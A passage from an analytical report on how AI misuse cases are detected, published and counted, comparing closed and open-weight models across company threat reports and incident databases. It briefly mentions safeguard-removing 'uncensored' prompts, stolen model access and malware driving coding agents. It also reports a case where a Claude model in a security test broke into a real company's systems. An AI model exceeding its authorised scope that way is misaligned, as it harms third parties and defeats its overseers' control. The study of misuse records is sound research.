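The mix of harms differs between companies too. Nine of the 14 operations that OpenAI described in six publications between February and October 2026 were influence operations, while Anthropic's ten cases from August 2025 were all hacking or fraud. Products may account for some of the difference, since Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an obvious choice for anyone writing malware. But the companies may also look hardest for the kinds of misuse that their investigators know best, so these counts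 are not good evidence that propagandists prefer ChatGPT and hackers prefer Claude.

In 2025 Anthropic suggested that its case studies, though specific to Claude, probably reflected patterns across all frontier models. That may be right for closed models with similar abilities and safeguards, but it is much more doubtful for self-hosted models, and OpenAI's reports contain some evidence against it.

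In the Chinese law enforcement case of February 2026, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. In June, OpenAI called it ironic that two other operations from China had used American AI, and said it could not determine why.

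Readers could easily classify the February case as "misuse of ChatGPT", although much of the AI work may have happened on other models. OpenAI warns that offenders may use different models at different points in an operation. When they do, the case is most likely to be named after the model whose provider publishes it. A count that records one model per case then attributes the whole operation to the closed model, even if an open-weight model wrote most of the propaganda.

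AI can also have a fairly small role in a published case. The Russian operation from October set up a fake research centre for Latin America. Much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. OpenAI said that both October operations closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI. Such cases belong in a record of AI misuse, but a comparison of harm that attributed everything the centre did to ChatGPT would overstate ChatGPT's role.

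### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published a study of a much larger group of offenders. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the techniques in a summary of each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

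The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, which is the finding they call most striking. If the two halves of the sample are about the same size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than seven points, so it isn't a good explanation for a gap of 23.

Selection could partly explain the rise. The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, and the researchers chose them because there was enough detail to identify the techniques. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

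The formula for recorded odds shows roughly how large that contribution would have to be to explain the whole rise. The sample had about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half and about 1.3 for every one in the second, so the odds rose by a factor of about 2.5. If the mix of people misusing Claude did not change at all, higher-risk accounts must have become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. This would happen, for example, if Anthropic documented one in ten accounts in both groups in the first half, and then in the second half documented one in four higher-risk accounts and still one in ten low-risk ones.

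That is a big change for one year, but it is possible. After the extortion case in its August 2025 report, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and another new detection method. August is near the boundary between the two halves of the study, and the case, which may have affected 17 or more organisations, is the sort that would get a high risk score. Better information can also raise the score of an account that Anthropic would have caught anyway. The scores are based partly on its classifiers and on threat intelligence, and an investigator who knows more about a user has more evidence of skill, intent and damage.

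Guru and colleagues argue that some of the rise is real because users asked for more help with work inside networks they had already broken into. For example, requests for help with finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while the development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12%. A change in attackers' habits would produce this pattern, but so would a new detector for activity inside networks. The shift in techniques therefore isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, and both probably played a part.

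The researchers also conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations. The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show this, because a share can rise while the total stays flat or falls.

Bans also shape the data, because Anthropic banned every account in the sample and its record of each one ends with the ban. Someone banned while writing malware can't go on to ask Claude for help inside a victim's network, and may finish the attack with another model. Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) had Claude help with lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Guru and colleagues take this and similar figures to mean that attackers use models more for preparation than for the later stages of an attack, but the bans may have lowered the figures for those later stages.

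The study is much better evidence of what is possible. Claude users sought help with all 14 of the tactics in the catalogue, and high-risk users appeared in the chat app, the API and Claude Code. Defenders can act on these findings without knowing how representative the accounts are. The study can't show whether hackers use Claude more than other models, closed or open-weight, because it includes nobody who used only other models. Some of the results also went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches, so when the same trend appears in both, it comes from the same sample.

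### Reasons to publish

Companies usually say they publish to help other defenders, and there is evidence that publishing helps. Anthropic found many of the accounts in its North Korean case through public reporting by others, then found more by exchanging information privately with partners. Publishing can also hinder offenders directly. The September 2026 report gives the aliases of one French-speaking hacker and the web address of his shop for stolen payment cards, which makes both harder to use again.

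When one company publishes a misuse scheme, other companies know what to search for and will tend to find more cases of it among their own users. Published cases may therefore cluster around the schemes that someone happened to find first.

Reputation also affects which cases companies publish. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the technology advisory company Forrester, describes a split between security professionals who learn from AI companies' threat reports and those who dismiss them as marketing. Forrester agrees that they are marketing. Lack of trust holds back sales of AI to businesses, and the reports portray the company as having detected an attack, stopped it and improved its defences. They also show policymakers that the company can regulate itself.

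Forrester nevertheless sides with the defenders of the reports. Its best argument is that only the AI companies can see this misuse, so a security team that ignores their reports can't learn about it elsewhere. It also points out that security firms rarely discuss attacks on themselves. A commercial motive is no reason to think a company invented a case, and some reports include unflattering facts. Anthropic discloses, for instance, that one attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks. The motive is a bigger problem for anyone counting cases, because a company that wants to look vigilant has little reason to publish the ones it missed.

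A company's policy interests can also influence which cases it publishes. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerns two networks that criticised American data centres and tariffs. One of the networks also appeared to be connected to accounts spreading false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of its impact scale and found that most posts got little or no engagement. PC Gamer wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI argues that the networks matter because they show which messages Chinese operators are testing. That is a fair reason to publish, but OpenAI also has a stake in the debate because it sells AI and needs data centres. It probably would not have published a separate report on an equally ineffective campaign against an unrelated industry.

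Misuse reports most resemble complaints about competitors when they concern distillation. Anthropic lists distillation as a harm area alongside biological misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google has reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world and calls them a type of corporate espionage (Google, 2026).

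Distillation may be a serious problem for these companies, but counting it as misuse biases any comparison between closed and open-weight models. Since anyone can download an open-weight model, nearly all recorded distillation will involve closed models, even if reporting is perfect. The comparison also depends heavily on the unit of counting. OpenAI's October announcement is one case if analysts count operations, but it is 18 times the size of Anthropic's whole study of hackers if they count accounts.

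### Reasons to keep quiet

Publishing can expose a company to legal trouble. In a July 2026 case that involved an accident rather than misuse, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it among other things of failing to be transparent with the public. OpenAI responded by pointing to the technical report it had published on the incident, according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*. A company lawyer could conclude that silence invites a lawsuit, or that a detailed report doesn't prevent one and may even supply evidence for it.

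Companies also have reason to keep their detection methods secret, because offenders study them. One of the networks in OpenAI's June report had analysed how Facebook detects coordinated accounts and had planned backup accounts to survive a ban. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report used AI agents to check whether security products had flagged its malware and to rewrite the malware until the products stopped flagging it. If a published case reveals which signal gave the offender away, other offenders may avoid that signal. A company might therefore prefer to publish cases that it caught by ordinary means, or that began with somebody else's tip.

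Embarrassment is harder to document as a reason for not publishing a case, because a company that stays quiet to avoid it won't say so. The closest evidence is Forrester's remark that security vendors reveal their own breaches only when forced to. AI companies may be more open, but they are probably less willing to publish a case in which their model helped someone steal from an important customer.

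### Developers that publish nothing

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared what eight of them disclosed. It listed public misuse reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Meta regularly publishes reports on influence operations on its social networks, but the Institute found no equivalent for its AI models. xAI had said that it aimed for public transparency about risk management, but not whether it would publish reports on misuse. For the three Chinese developers, the Institute cited national rules that require providers to report misuse to the authorities, which does not make the cases public.

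Four of the five silent developers are well known for open-weight models, but these companies can still observe some use of their models. DeepSeek, for example, runs its own chatbot, and Z.ai told the Institute that it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, which is possible only for copies under its control. Openness may explain part of the gap in the record, but if these companies publish nothing about misuse on their own services, lack of visibility can't be the whole reason.

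xAI is the most useful comparison, because people mostly use its Grok models through a service, just as they use ChatGPT. If the record favours closed models in general, misuse of Grok should be about as likely to appear as misuse of ChatGPT. If it mainly favours companies that publish threat reports, Grok cases should be scarcer relative to actual misuse, and should come mostly from journalists and victims. Grok does appear in the AI Incident Database, so a closed model doesn't need a threat report to get there. Without knowing how much people misuse each model, however, nobody can tell whether Grok appears as often as it should.

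Suppose, as an invented example, that companies with threat reports account for 60% of detected misuse on closed models, and companies without them for 40%. If one in ten cases becomes public from the first group and one in a hundred from the second, the first group would supply 94% of the published closed-model cases. That share would mostly reflect those companies' willingness to publish, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that their models are especially dangerous. Penalising companies for the number of cases they disclose would give them a good reason to stop publishing them.

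### How much the publishing companies leave out

Even OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less than they know. The 40 networks OpenAI reported in 20 months can hardly be all the organised misuse of a service as large as ChatGPT. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a 2026 remark about hackers and other attackers by John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. He was stating an assumption, and Google sells products that defend against such attacks. But if he's even roughly right, published cases cover a tiny proportion of the attackers who use AI.

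Companies share some unpublished cases with a smaller audience. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats to their most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute notes that it is unclear how the companies use this agreement. Companies publish other cases late. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations from as early as December 2025, so the public may have waited nine months to learn of some of them. A count of early 2026 cases made that summer would have missed any first published in the September report.

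These omissions reduce the share of closed models in the record, which counteracts the bias from detection. In the invented example with 1,000 closed-model cases and 3,000 open-weight ones, companies and others published one in ten of the closed-model cases that they had detected and traced to a model, and the inclusion ratio was 6.3. If they published only one in a hundred and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 0.63, and the record would underrepresent closed models despite their tenfold advantage in detection. Finding out which publication rate is more realistic would require the number of cases each company has confirmed as well as the number it has published, but the threat reports give only the number published.

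## How incident databases count cases and name the model involved

To turn a company's threat report into entries, the people who maintain an incident database have to decide how many incidents the report describes, which AI systems were involved and who made those systems. They make the same decisions about news stories on deepfakes and scams, usually with much less information. These decisions affect how many entries closed models get and whether an open-weight model is mentioned at all.

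### How an entry begins

People submit incidents to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a form on its site, which also has a public queue of submissions. Readers can propose further reports for an existing entry. For each entry, an editor lists the AI system's developers, its deployers (whoever put it to use), those it harmed and the systems involved. *Incident 1201*, which covers Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, names Anthropic as the developer, and its listed deployers include ransomware sellers and the government of North Korea.

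AIM has no such editor, and its software groups articles by event rather than by case. An arrest, an indictment and a verdict are arguably three events, so one fraud may produce several entries if the press keeps covering it.

The two methods also handle threat reports differently. The AIID can work directly from a company's website, while AIM depends on what journalists choose to report. Of the three reports attached to AIID incident 1201, one is Anthropic's own announcement and the other two are news stories that lead with a hacker who used Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion. A database built only from those news stories would have recorded the extortion but might have missed the North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs, although Anthropic disclosed both on the same day.

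### Cases, entries and reports

A single entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can contain several unrelated cases. Incident 1054 covers an April 2025 report from Anthropic. According to the database's *Anthropic* page, the report described four kinds of misuse. One actor ran more than 100 social media bots for paying clients, another tested leaked passwords to get into security cameras, a third ran a recruitment fraud in Eastern Europe, and a novice developed sophisticated malware. These cases had different offenders, victims and harms, but they share an entry because they came from the same report.

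The description of incident 1201 likewise mentions three of the ten cases in Anthropic's report. Here the grouping also hides a type of harm, because the MIT classification gives each entry only one main category. The category for 1201 is cyberattacks and weapons, so anyone who uses the classification to count frauds will miss the North Korean job scheme.

The database handles OpenAI's reports similarly. Incident 774 is a single entry for the covert influence operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024, and it names operators linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel.

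The editors don't always group cases this way. In each of three entries dated 30 July 2026, numbers 1627 to 1629, one of Anthropic's Claude models was supposed to attack a fictional target during a security test but broke into a real company's systems instead. Each entry had 16 reports by late November, which together with the shared date suggests that they probably have most of their sources in common. Three accidents that came to light together therefore count as three incidents, while the four misuse cases in entry 1054 count as one. If this is common, comparing entries will make misuse look rarer relative to accidents than it is.

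The database lists an incident as a "variant" under an earlier entry if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. The four cases in 1054 don't fit that definition, because their harms differ. The rule could still affect comparisons between models, because an editor can establish that two scams used the same system only if somebody has identified it. Repeated misuse of ChatGPT could therefore end up under one entry, while similar scams with unidentified models would each get their own.

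The number of reports attached to each entry measures press attention, so counting them doesn't solve the problem. The table compares five entries that are based on reports by Anthropic or OpenAI.

| AIID entry | Cases described | Reports attached |
|---|---|---|
| 774: influence operations | At least 4 | 3 |
| 1054: four kinds of misuse | 4 | 5 |
| 1201: extortion, job fraud, ransomware | At least 3 | 3 |
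| 1263: Chinese espionage with Claude Code | 1 | 34 |
| 1687: missile software in Yemen | 1 | 1 |

The espionage campaign is one of 13 cases in this table (8%), one of five entries (20%) and the subject of 34 of 46 reports (74%). All three shares are correct, but measuring how often people misuse closed models requires the number of cases, and the database is organised by entries. Threat reports mostly concern closed models, so grouping their cases into entries lowers the closed-model count. This offsets some of the increase in that count that comes from closed-model misuse being detected more often.

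Entries can differ in size by much more than this. In the study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues, the two AIID entries for 2024 represented two instances, while the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from three composite entries, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Of the other nine, six concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests.

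Entries can also be dated well after the harm began. Incident 1201 is dated 27 August 2025, when Anthropic published its report, although the extortion took place in July. In Allmendinger and colleagues' merged dataset, the record date came a median of 117 days after the harm began, where both dates were known. For a quarter of those incidents, the gap was 485 days or more. A cluster of closed-model misuse entries in one month may mean only that a company published a report that month.

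### Merging the databases

Anyone who combines the databases has to find the duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues began by joining records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then used a language model to discard AIM events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Next, they looked for records dated within 45 days of each other with similar titles and summaries, and used the model to identify which of these described the same incident. They counted later lawsuits, investigations and fines as part of the original incident.

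The researchers instructed the model to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate, "whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is sensible if the aim is to lose as little as possible, but it means the total of 9,001 incidents probably still contains some duplicates. Cases with a lot of press coverage, including the best-known misuse of Claude and ChatGPT, are the most likely to have left several records.

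The procedure removes some of the double counting by merging records, but it doesn't split them. The four cases in incident 1054 therefore remain one incident in the merged data.

### Which model gets a name

Allmendinger and colleagues classified 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents (43%) as misuse or the work of malicious actors. For 1,706 of these (45%), the sources named no "AI actor", meaning no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. The model's developer is identified in fewer than the remaining 55%, because sources can name the deployer but not the developer. For instance, a source might identify a company that ran a scam but not the voice-cloning software it used.

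Databases name the model more often for some kinds of misuse than for others, mostly because of what the first source knew. Victims and journalists rarely know which model produced a voice or a video, so an editor relying on them can only record the developer as unknown, whereas a threat report gives the name. If the model is closed, its provider may also be able to supply the name later.

A coding rule probably also hides some misuse of self-hosted models. The researchers' codebook counts a political fake as misuse if a campaign, a state or another identifiable group made or spread it. It counts a single fake of unknown origin as false information, a separate category. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing at motives. However, a provider can sometimes trace a fake made with its hosted model to a customer, so fakes made with self-hosted models are somewhat more likely to be left out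 of the misuse category.

Another difficulty is that an AI product often contains another company's model. If someone builds an app for making sexual deepfakes on an open-weight image model, a database could name either the company behind the app or the one behind the model as the developer. Allmendinger and colleagues count whoever offers the finished system under its own name as the developer, and record the model's supplier separately as an "upstream provider". Their rule applies equally to apps built on Claude or GPT. Whether it hides open-weight models more than closed ones depends on how often misuse involves a finished app, and nobody has counted that. The researchers gained only 53 incidents when they added upstream providers to their analysis of companies registered with the US securities regulator, but many developers of open-weight models are not on that register.

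The AIID records both the product and the model where possible. In incident 1661, a ransomware operator used an agent in Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere. The entry's title mentions only Cursor, but its list of systems includes Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader who searches titles for "Claude" would miss the case.

Searching by label can also miss cases, because the same model can appear under many names. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for "Claude", "Claude AI models", "Claude Code" and individual versions such as "Claude Opus 4.6". On 24 November 2026, the "Claude" page did not include incident 1263, the espionage campaign with 34 reports, because editors had listed it under "Claude Code". Anyone who treated the "Claude" page as a complete list would miss the most widely reported misuse of Claude in the database.

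### A Llama case under OpenAI's name

Incident 939 shows how hard it can be to assign a case to one model. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), the users used ChatGPT to analyse documents, write sales pitches for tools that monitored social media, and edit and debug the tools' code. The tools ran on models that OpenAI hadn't made. The surveillance system was meant to report in real time on anti-state speech on Western social media. The AI Incident Database includes the case on its *OpenAI models* page, even though, according to that page, the system was believed to run on Meta's open-weight Llama model.

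The database's editors listed OpenAI, Meta and "various open-source AI developers" among the developers, and Llama alongside ChatGPT among the systems. The entry also appears on the AI Incident Database's page for Llama. The lists don't show which model was used for what, so whether a researcher classifies the case as closed or open-weight misuse depends on the rule they choose.

| Rule for counting incident 939 | Closed | Open-weight |
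|---|---|---|
| The model whose provider found the case | 1 | 0 |
| Every model that the entry names, by type | 1 | 1 |
| One case, split equally between the types | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model believed to run the surveillance | 0 | 1 |

The last rule is probably the best for a study of harm, since debugging help is a small contribution compared with monitoring people's speech. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires a description of the whole operation, and a provider can usually describe only the part it saw.

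How the case came to light matters at least as much as the label. OpenAI found an apparent Llama case because someone working on the tool asked ChatGPT for help with the code. If that person had also used a self-hosted model for debugging, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. Open-weight misuse discovered this way is therefore a biased sample of all open-weight misuse, because it includes only operations whose members also used a closed model. It leaves out people who avoided closed models out of caution or because they could not afford them. Such cases make the record look as if criminals and governments usually combine the two kinds of model, whether or not they do.

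### Operations that used several models

Other entries involve several companies. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for software developers. According to incident 1210 in the AI Incident Database, the malware used AI coding agents already installed on victims' computers, including Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for sensitive files. Anthropic could at most have seen the requests that went to Claude, and Google those that went to Gemini. Anyone who examined the published package could see the whole scheme in the malware's code.

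Incident 898 concerns "LLMjacking", in which criminals use stolen passwords or keys to run AI models at someone else's expense. The entry lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs, along with models hosted by Mistral and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If each provider had published a report on the thefts it noticed, the same criminals could have appeared under different names in half a dozen reports.

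An operation split across several providers' models may be counted several times if each provider publishes the part it sees, or go unreported if each part looks harmless. For example, a fraudster could ask one model for a friendly letter, another for a photograph of a middle-aged engineer and a third for a translation, and none of the three providers would have much reason to be suspicious.

When an operation uses both a closed model and a self-hosted one, the count is skewed towards closed models, because only the closed model's provider can publish the part that used its model. OpenAI did this with the Chinese law enforcement case of February 2026.

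### What "fewer than 2%" measures

Allmendinger and colleagues state in their abstract that AI actors report fewer than 2% of incidents. This seems to contradict the idea that the record relies heavily on companies' own reports. If providers report so few incidents, their ability to monitor customers could hardly distort the record much.

But the figure counts only incidents that companies reported in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because the researchers wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the harms of AI. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC, and another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. Of the remaining 1,901, 33 (1.7%) had a filing in which a company reported the incident itself. A threat report on a company's website does not count, so an attack described in detail in Google's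 threat intelligence series would still be unreported by this measure unless Google's parent company, Alphabet, also reported it in an SEC filing.

The measure also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, because neither is among the study's registered companies. Both are linked to many incidents. Misuse makes up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the sample, or roughly 150. Many of these misuse cases concern platforms. The researchers give the example of deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, where the registered company showed the advertisement but may have had nothing to do with the model that made it.

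Nobody has calculated the equivalent figure for threat reports across the whole merged dataset. It could well be low too, since the dataset includes car crashes, biased algorithms and thousands of deepfakes that no AI developer investigated. Even if it is low, the dataset could still rely heavily on providers for cases of language model misuse, which often leave no public trace and appear only in the provider's logs.

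### A small count by source of discovery

The AIID's pages allow a rough test of that reliance. The Claude page as it stood on 24 November 2026 and the Anthropic page of 12 August 2026 together link to 40 different incidents, while a 2026 version of the page for "OpenAI models" links to six.

An entry counts as misuse if someone deliberately used one of the companies' models, or a product running on one, to cause harm. This excludes accidents, copyright disputes, invented quotations and audits of what chatbots say. An entry counts as company-reported if its title or description credits the company with finding the case or uses the company's label for the offenders. If the pages don't indicate who found the case, its source counts as unclear.

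| Pages | Misuse entries | Company's own report | Source unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Anthropic | 10 | 5 (1054, 1201, 1263, 1395, 1687) | 5 (975, 1210, 1430, 1661, 1680) |
| OpenAI models | 3 | 2 (774, 939) | 1 (898) |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 6 |

At least seven of the 13 entries (54%) therefore rest on what a provider found and published. The share could be higher, because providers may also have found some of the six unclear cases, though outsiders probably found several of them. In Incident 1430, for example, Claude was used to help steal Mexican government data, and the victims or a security firm could have discovered the theft.

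These seven entries are about 0.4% of the roughly 1,800 incidents in the AIID. A provider's report can thus supply a negligible share of the database and still be its main source on misuse of that provider's models.

The result changes a little under different counting rules. In incident 1395, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, a practice called distillation. Distillation is a doubtful case of misuse for comparisons with open-weight models, and leaving the incident out gives six of 12. The count excludes incident 968, in which a Russian network flooded the internet with false articles so that chatbots would repeat them, because the network was manipulating chatbots rather than using them. Including it gives seven of 14. Making both changes gives six of 13, or 46%.

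Counting cases instead of entries raises the providers' share. The seven provider entries describe at least 15 cases, because three of them combine several. If each of the six other entries is one case, providers supplied 15 of 21, or 71%. Incident 975 complicates this count because it covers at least 10,000 chatbots, some of them running on models whose safeguards users had bypassed. It could count as one case or as 10,000, depending on the purpose of the count.

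The sample is small and not random. The OpenAI part is especially incomplete because ChatGPT has its own page. The entry on AkiraBot, a spam program that security researchers discovered, doesn't appear under "OpenAI models" even though the program used them. A full count for OpenAI might therefore give outsiders a larger share. The Anthropic and Claude pages overlap a good deal, so it is less likely that many entries are missing, but the Anthropic page is three months older.

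The rough figure of one half helps in estimating the inclusion ratio. All 13 entries involve at least one closed model, and six would remain without the providers' reports. If the same held across the database, and developers of open-weight models contributed no cases of their own, provider reports alone would roughly double the number of closed-model entries. That bias is substantial, but much smaller than the tenfold detection advantage in the invented example. The estimate also leaves out cases in which an outsider found the misuse and the provider only supplied the model's name.

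### One source that looks like two

Entries can rest on a provider's report without making this obvious. The August 2025 entry has reports from three websites, but all of them trace back to Anthropic's investigation. In incident 939, at least one of the six reports, from startupnews.fyi, repeats what OpenAI's researchers had said about the surveillance tool.

The problem is harder to spot when the second source is a respected study. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes results from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, but a reader could easily take it as independent confirmation because Verizon is a telecommunications company and doesn't sell Claude.

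The pattern deserves more weight if the two publications drew on independent data. Suppose a real change in hackers' habits would make a certain result twice as likely to appear in a dataset. Finding that result in two independent datasets should multiply the odds of a real change by four. If both publications used the same accounts, the odds should only double. If the result came from a change in how Anthropic detects misuse, Verizon's report would contain the same error, because it includes none of the people Anthropic failed to catch.

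## Misuse found by people outside the provider

Outsiders probably found several of the 13 misuse entries in the small count. They can often detect misuse without a provider's logs. Victims see forged photographs, police search suspects' phones, and researchers scan the internet for computers that run AI models. Some of these methods work equally well for closed and self-hosted models, and a few work better for self-hosted ones.

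How much they reduce the bias depends on how often they succeed. If a provider notices a case with probability *p*, and outsiders independently notice it with probability *o*, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

Suppose that providers notice 20% of closed-model cases and no self-hosted ones (again, the numbers are invented). If outsiders find 1% of cases of either kind, closed-model cases are about 21 times as likely to come to light. If outsiders find 30%, they are only about 1.5 times as likely (44% against 30%). The difference in detection should therefore be large for harms that nobody outside the provider can see, and small for harms with a victim who complains. But outsiders also have to work out which model was involved, and they are often worse at that than at noticing the harm.

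### Scans of exposed servers

The largest published attempt to observe self-hosted models directly is *Silent Brothers*, released in January 2026 by the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

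Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed computers, or hosts, in 130 countries. Many hosts were visible only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while the 13% they saw more than 100 times made up nearly 76% of the observations.

Anyone who connects to an exposed host can usually see which models it has. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common families, in that order, whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days. Finding out who owns a host is much harder. More than half of the hosts were on the networks of telecoms companies, which include home internet connections, and for almost a fifth the researchers couldn't establish the type of network.

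The researchers inferred possible misuse from system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, because a scan of this kind doesn't show what people ask the models to do. They could read the prompts for roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to Reuters' story on the study in Carrier Management (2026). That is about 2% of all the models observed. The researchers also found at least 201 hosts, or 0.1% of the total, with a standard "uncensored" prompt that removes safeguards. The true figure must be higher, because most prompts were hidden and a model with altered parameters needs no such prompt.

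| What the researchers found | Number | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed hosts | 175,108 | Strangers could have used them |
| Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 | They were available for long enough to be useful |
| Hosts with a standard prompt removing safeguards | At least 201 | Somebody wanted a model that would not refuse |
| Attacks or victims traced to a host | None reported | |

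These findings show exposure to misuse but don't prove that misuse occurred. The owner of an uncensored model could be a fraudster, a novelist or a security tester. A stranger may also be using an innocent owner's model to write spam at the owner's expense, with nothing unusual in the system prompt. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". He may well be right, but proving it would require the requests themselves or evidence linking a victim to a host.

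The study's entry in the OECD's AIM database, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open-source models for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. Reuters had written only that hackers could do so. AIM's software classified the event as an incident with realised harms, although it also recorded that the article described no discrete incident. Open-weight misuse can thus enter the record on weaker evidence than a typical threat report offers, and this one entry could represent thousands of crimes or very few.

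Exposed hosts are also an unrepresentative sample of self-hosted models. The scan misses anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting, and a careful offender has good reason to keep it. The number of exposed hosts also depends on the method used to count them. *Ollama Drama*, a separate investigation by Censys, found 10,600 instances identified with high confidence, whereas the figure of 175,108 includes every host that appeared at any point in 293 days.

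### Malware and criminal chatbots

Security researchers who obtain a piece of malware can examine its code. If the program sends requests to an AI model while it runs, the code has to include a way to reach that model, such as a web address or an access key. An analyst can use this to link the program to a closed model without seeing the provider's logs. AkiraBot and the malicious Nx packages both relied on closed models while they ran.

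Malware analysis works much less well when a criminal only asks a chatbot to write the malware. In the zero-day case, for example, Google's analysts couldn't identify the model. The method is therefore more likely to detect AI use when the malware itself calls a model. A self-hosted model can leave similar evidence if the malware names it, but not if the criminal used the model privately and released only the resulting malware.

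Criminals also sell chatbots to one another. A seller can adapt an open-weight model, or can rename a closed one and pass customers' requests through stolen accounts. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned (trained further) for malicious tasks, and they report thousands of open-weight text models altered to disable safeguards. The "LLMjacking" entry in the AI Incident Database shows that criminals steal access to closed models too. But the availability of these models doesn't show that anyone has used them to commit a crime, and many people who download an altered model will never hurt anyone.

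The brand names of criminal chatbots complicate comparisons of closed and open-weight models. An undercover researcher who buys a subscription learns the product's brand name but may not learn which model it runs on. A provider might later identify the model, but only if it is closed.

### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

Outsiders supply much of what the public knows about CSAM made with AI, and their evidence points towards open-weight models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this material. Casper and colleagues say the same in almost the same words. The two statements shouldn't count as independent confirmation, since Casper helped write the Safety Report and Bengio co-wrote Casper's paper.

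Casper and colleagues cite, among others, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that runs a hotline for abuse imagery and has legal permission to view it. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for these offenders because they run locally, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. The Foundation's analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums advise each other against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who try to use them. Members' reasons for avoiding cloud-based models include surveillance, data retention and the risk that a company could link the activity to a person.

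This is some of the best direct evidence for the mechanism behind the suspected bias. These offenders avoid closed models because they expect providers to be watching, so providers' records will tend to miss the most careful offenders. The evidence doesn't establish how common such caution is, because a forum that bans users of cloud-based models will be full of people who use something else, and an analyst who reads it won't see offenders who use a commercial app and tell nobody.

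The hotline's figures aren't broken down by model, so they can't show whether the claim about open-weight models is correct, although they are often quoted alongside it. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts recorded 491 reports with realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The reports led to 8,029 criminal images and videos. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

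That last increase, of more than 26,000%, has become the headline figure, but the total number of files grew by only about 15%, and the number of still images fell by roughly a third. The 15,036 files found over the two years imply a total of about 7,000 for 2024. The Foundation says that several open-source video models came out in 2025, and its analysts think that offenders may have moved from images to video. It also warns that its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Some of the same pattern could have appeared if analysts had spent more time on forums where people exchange videos.

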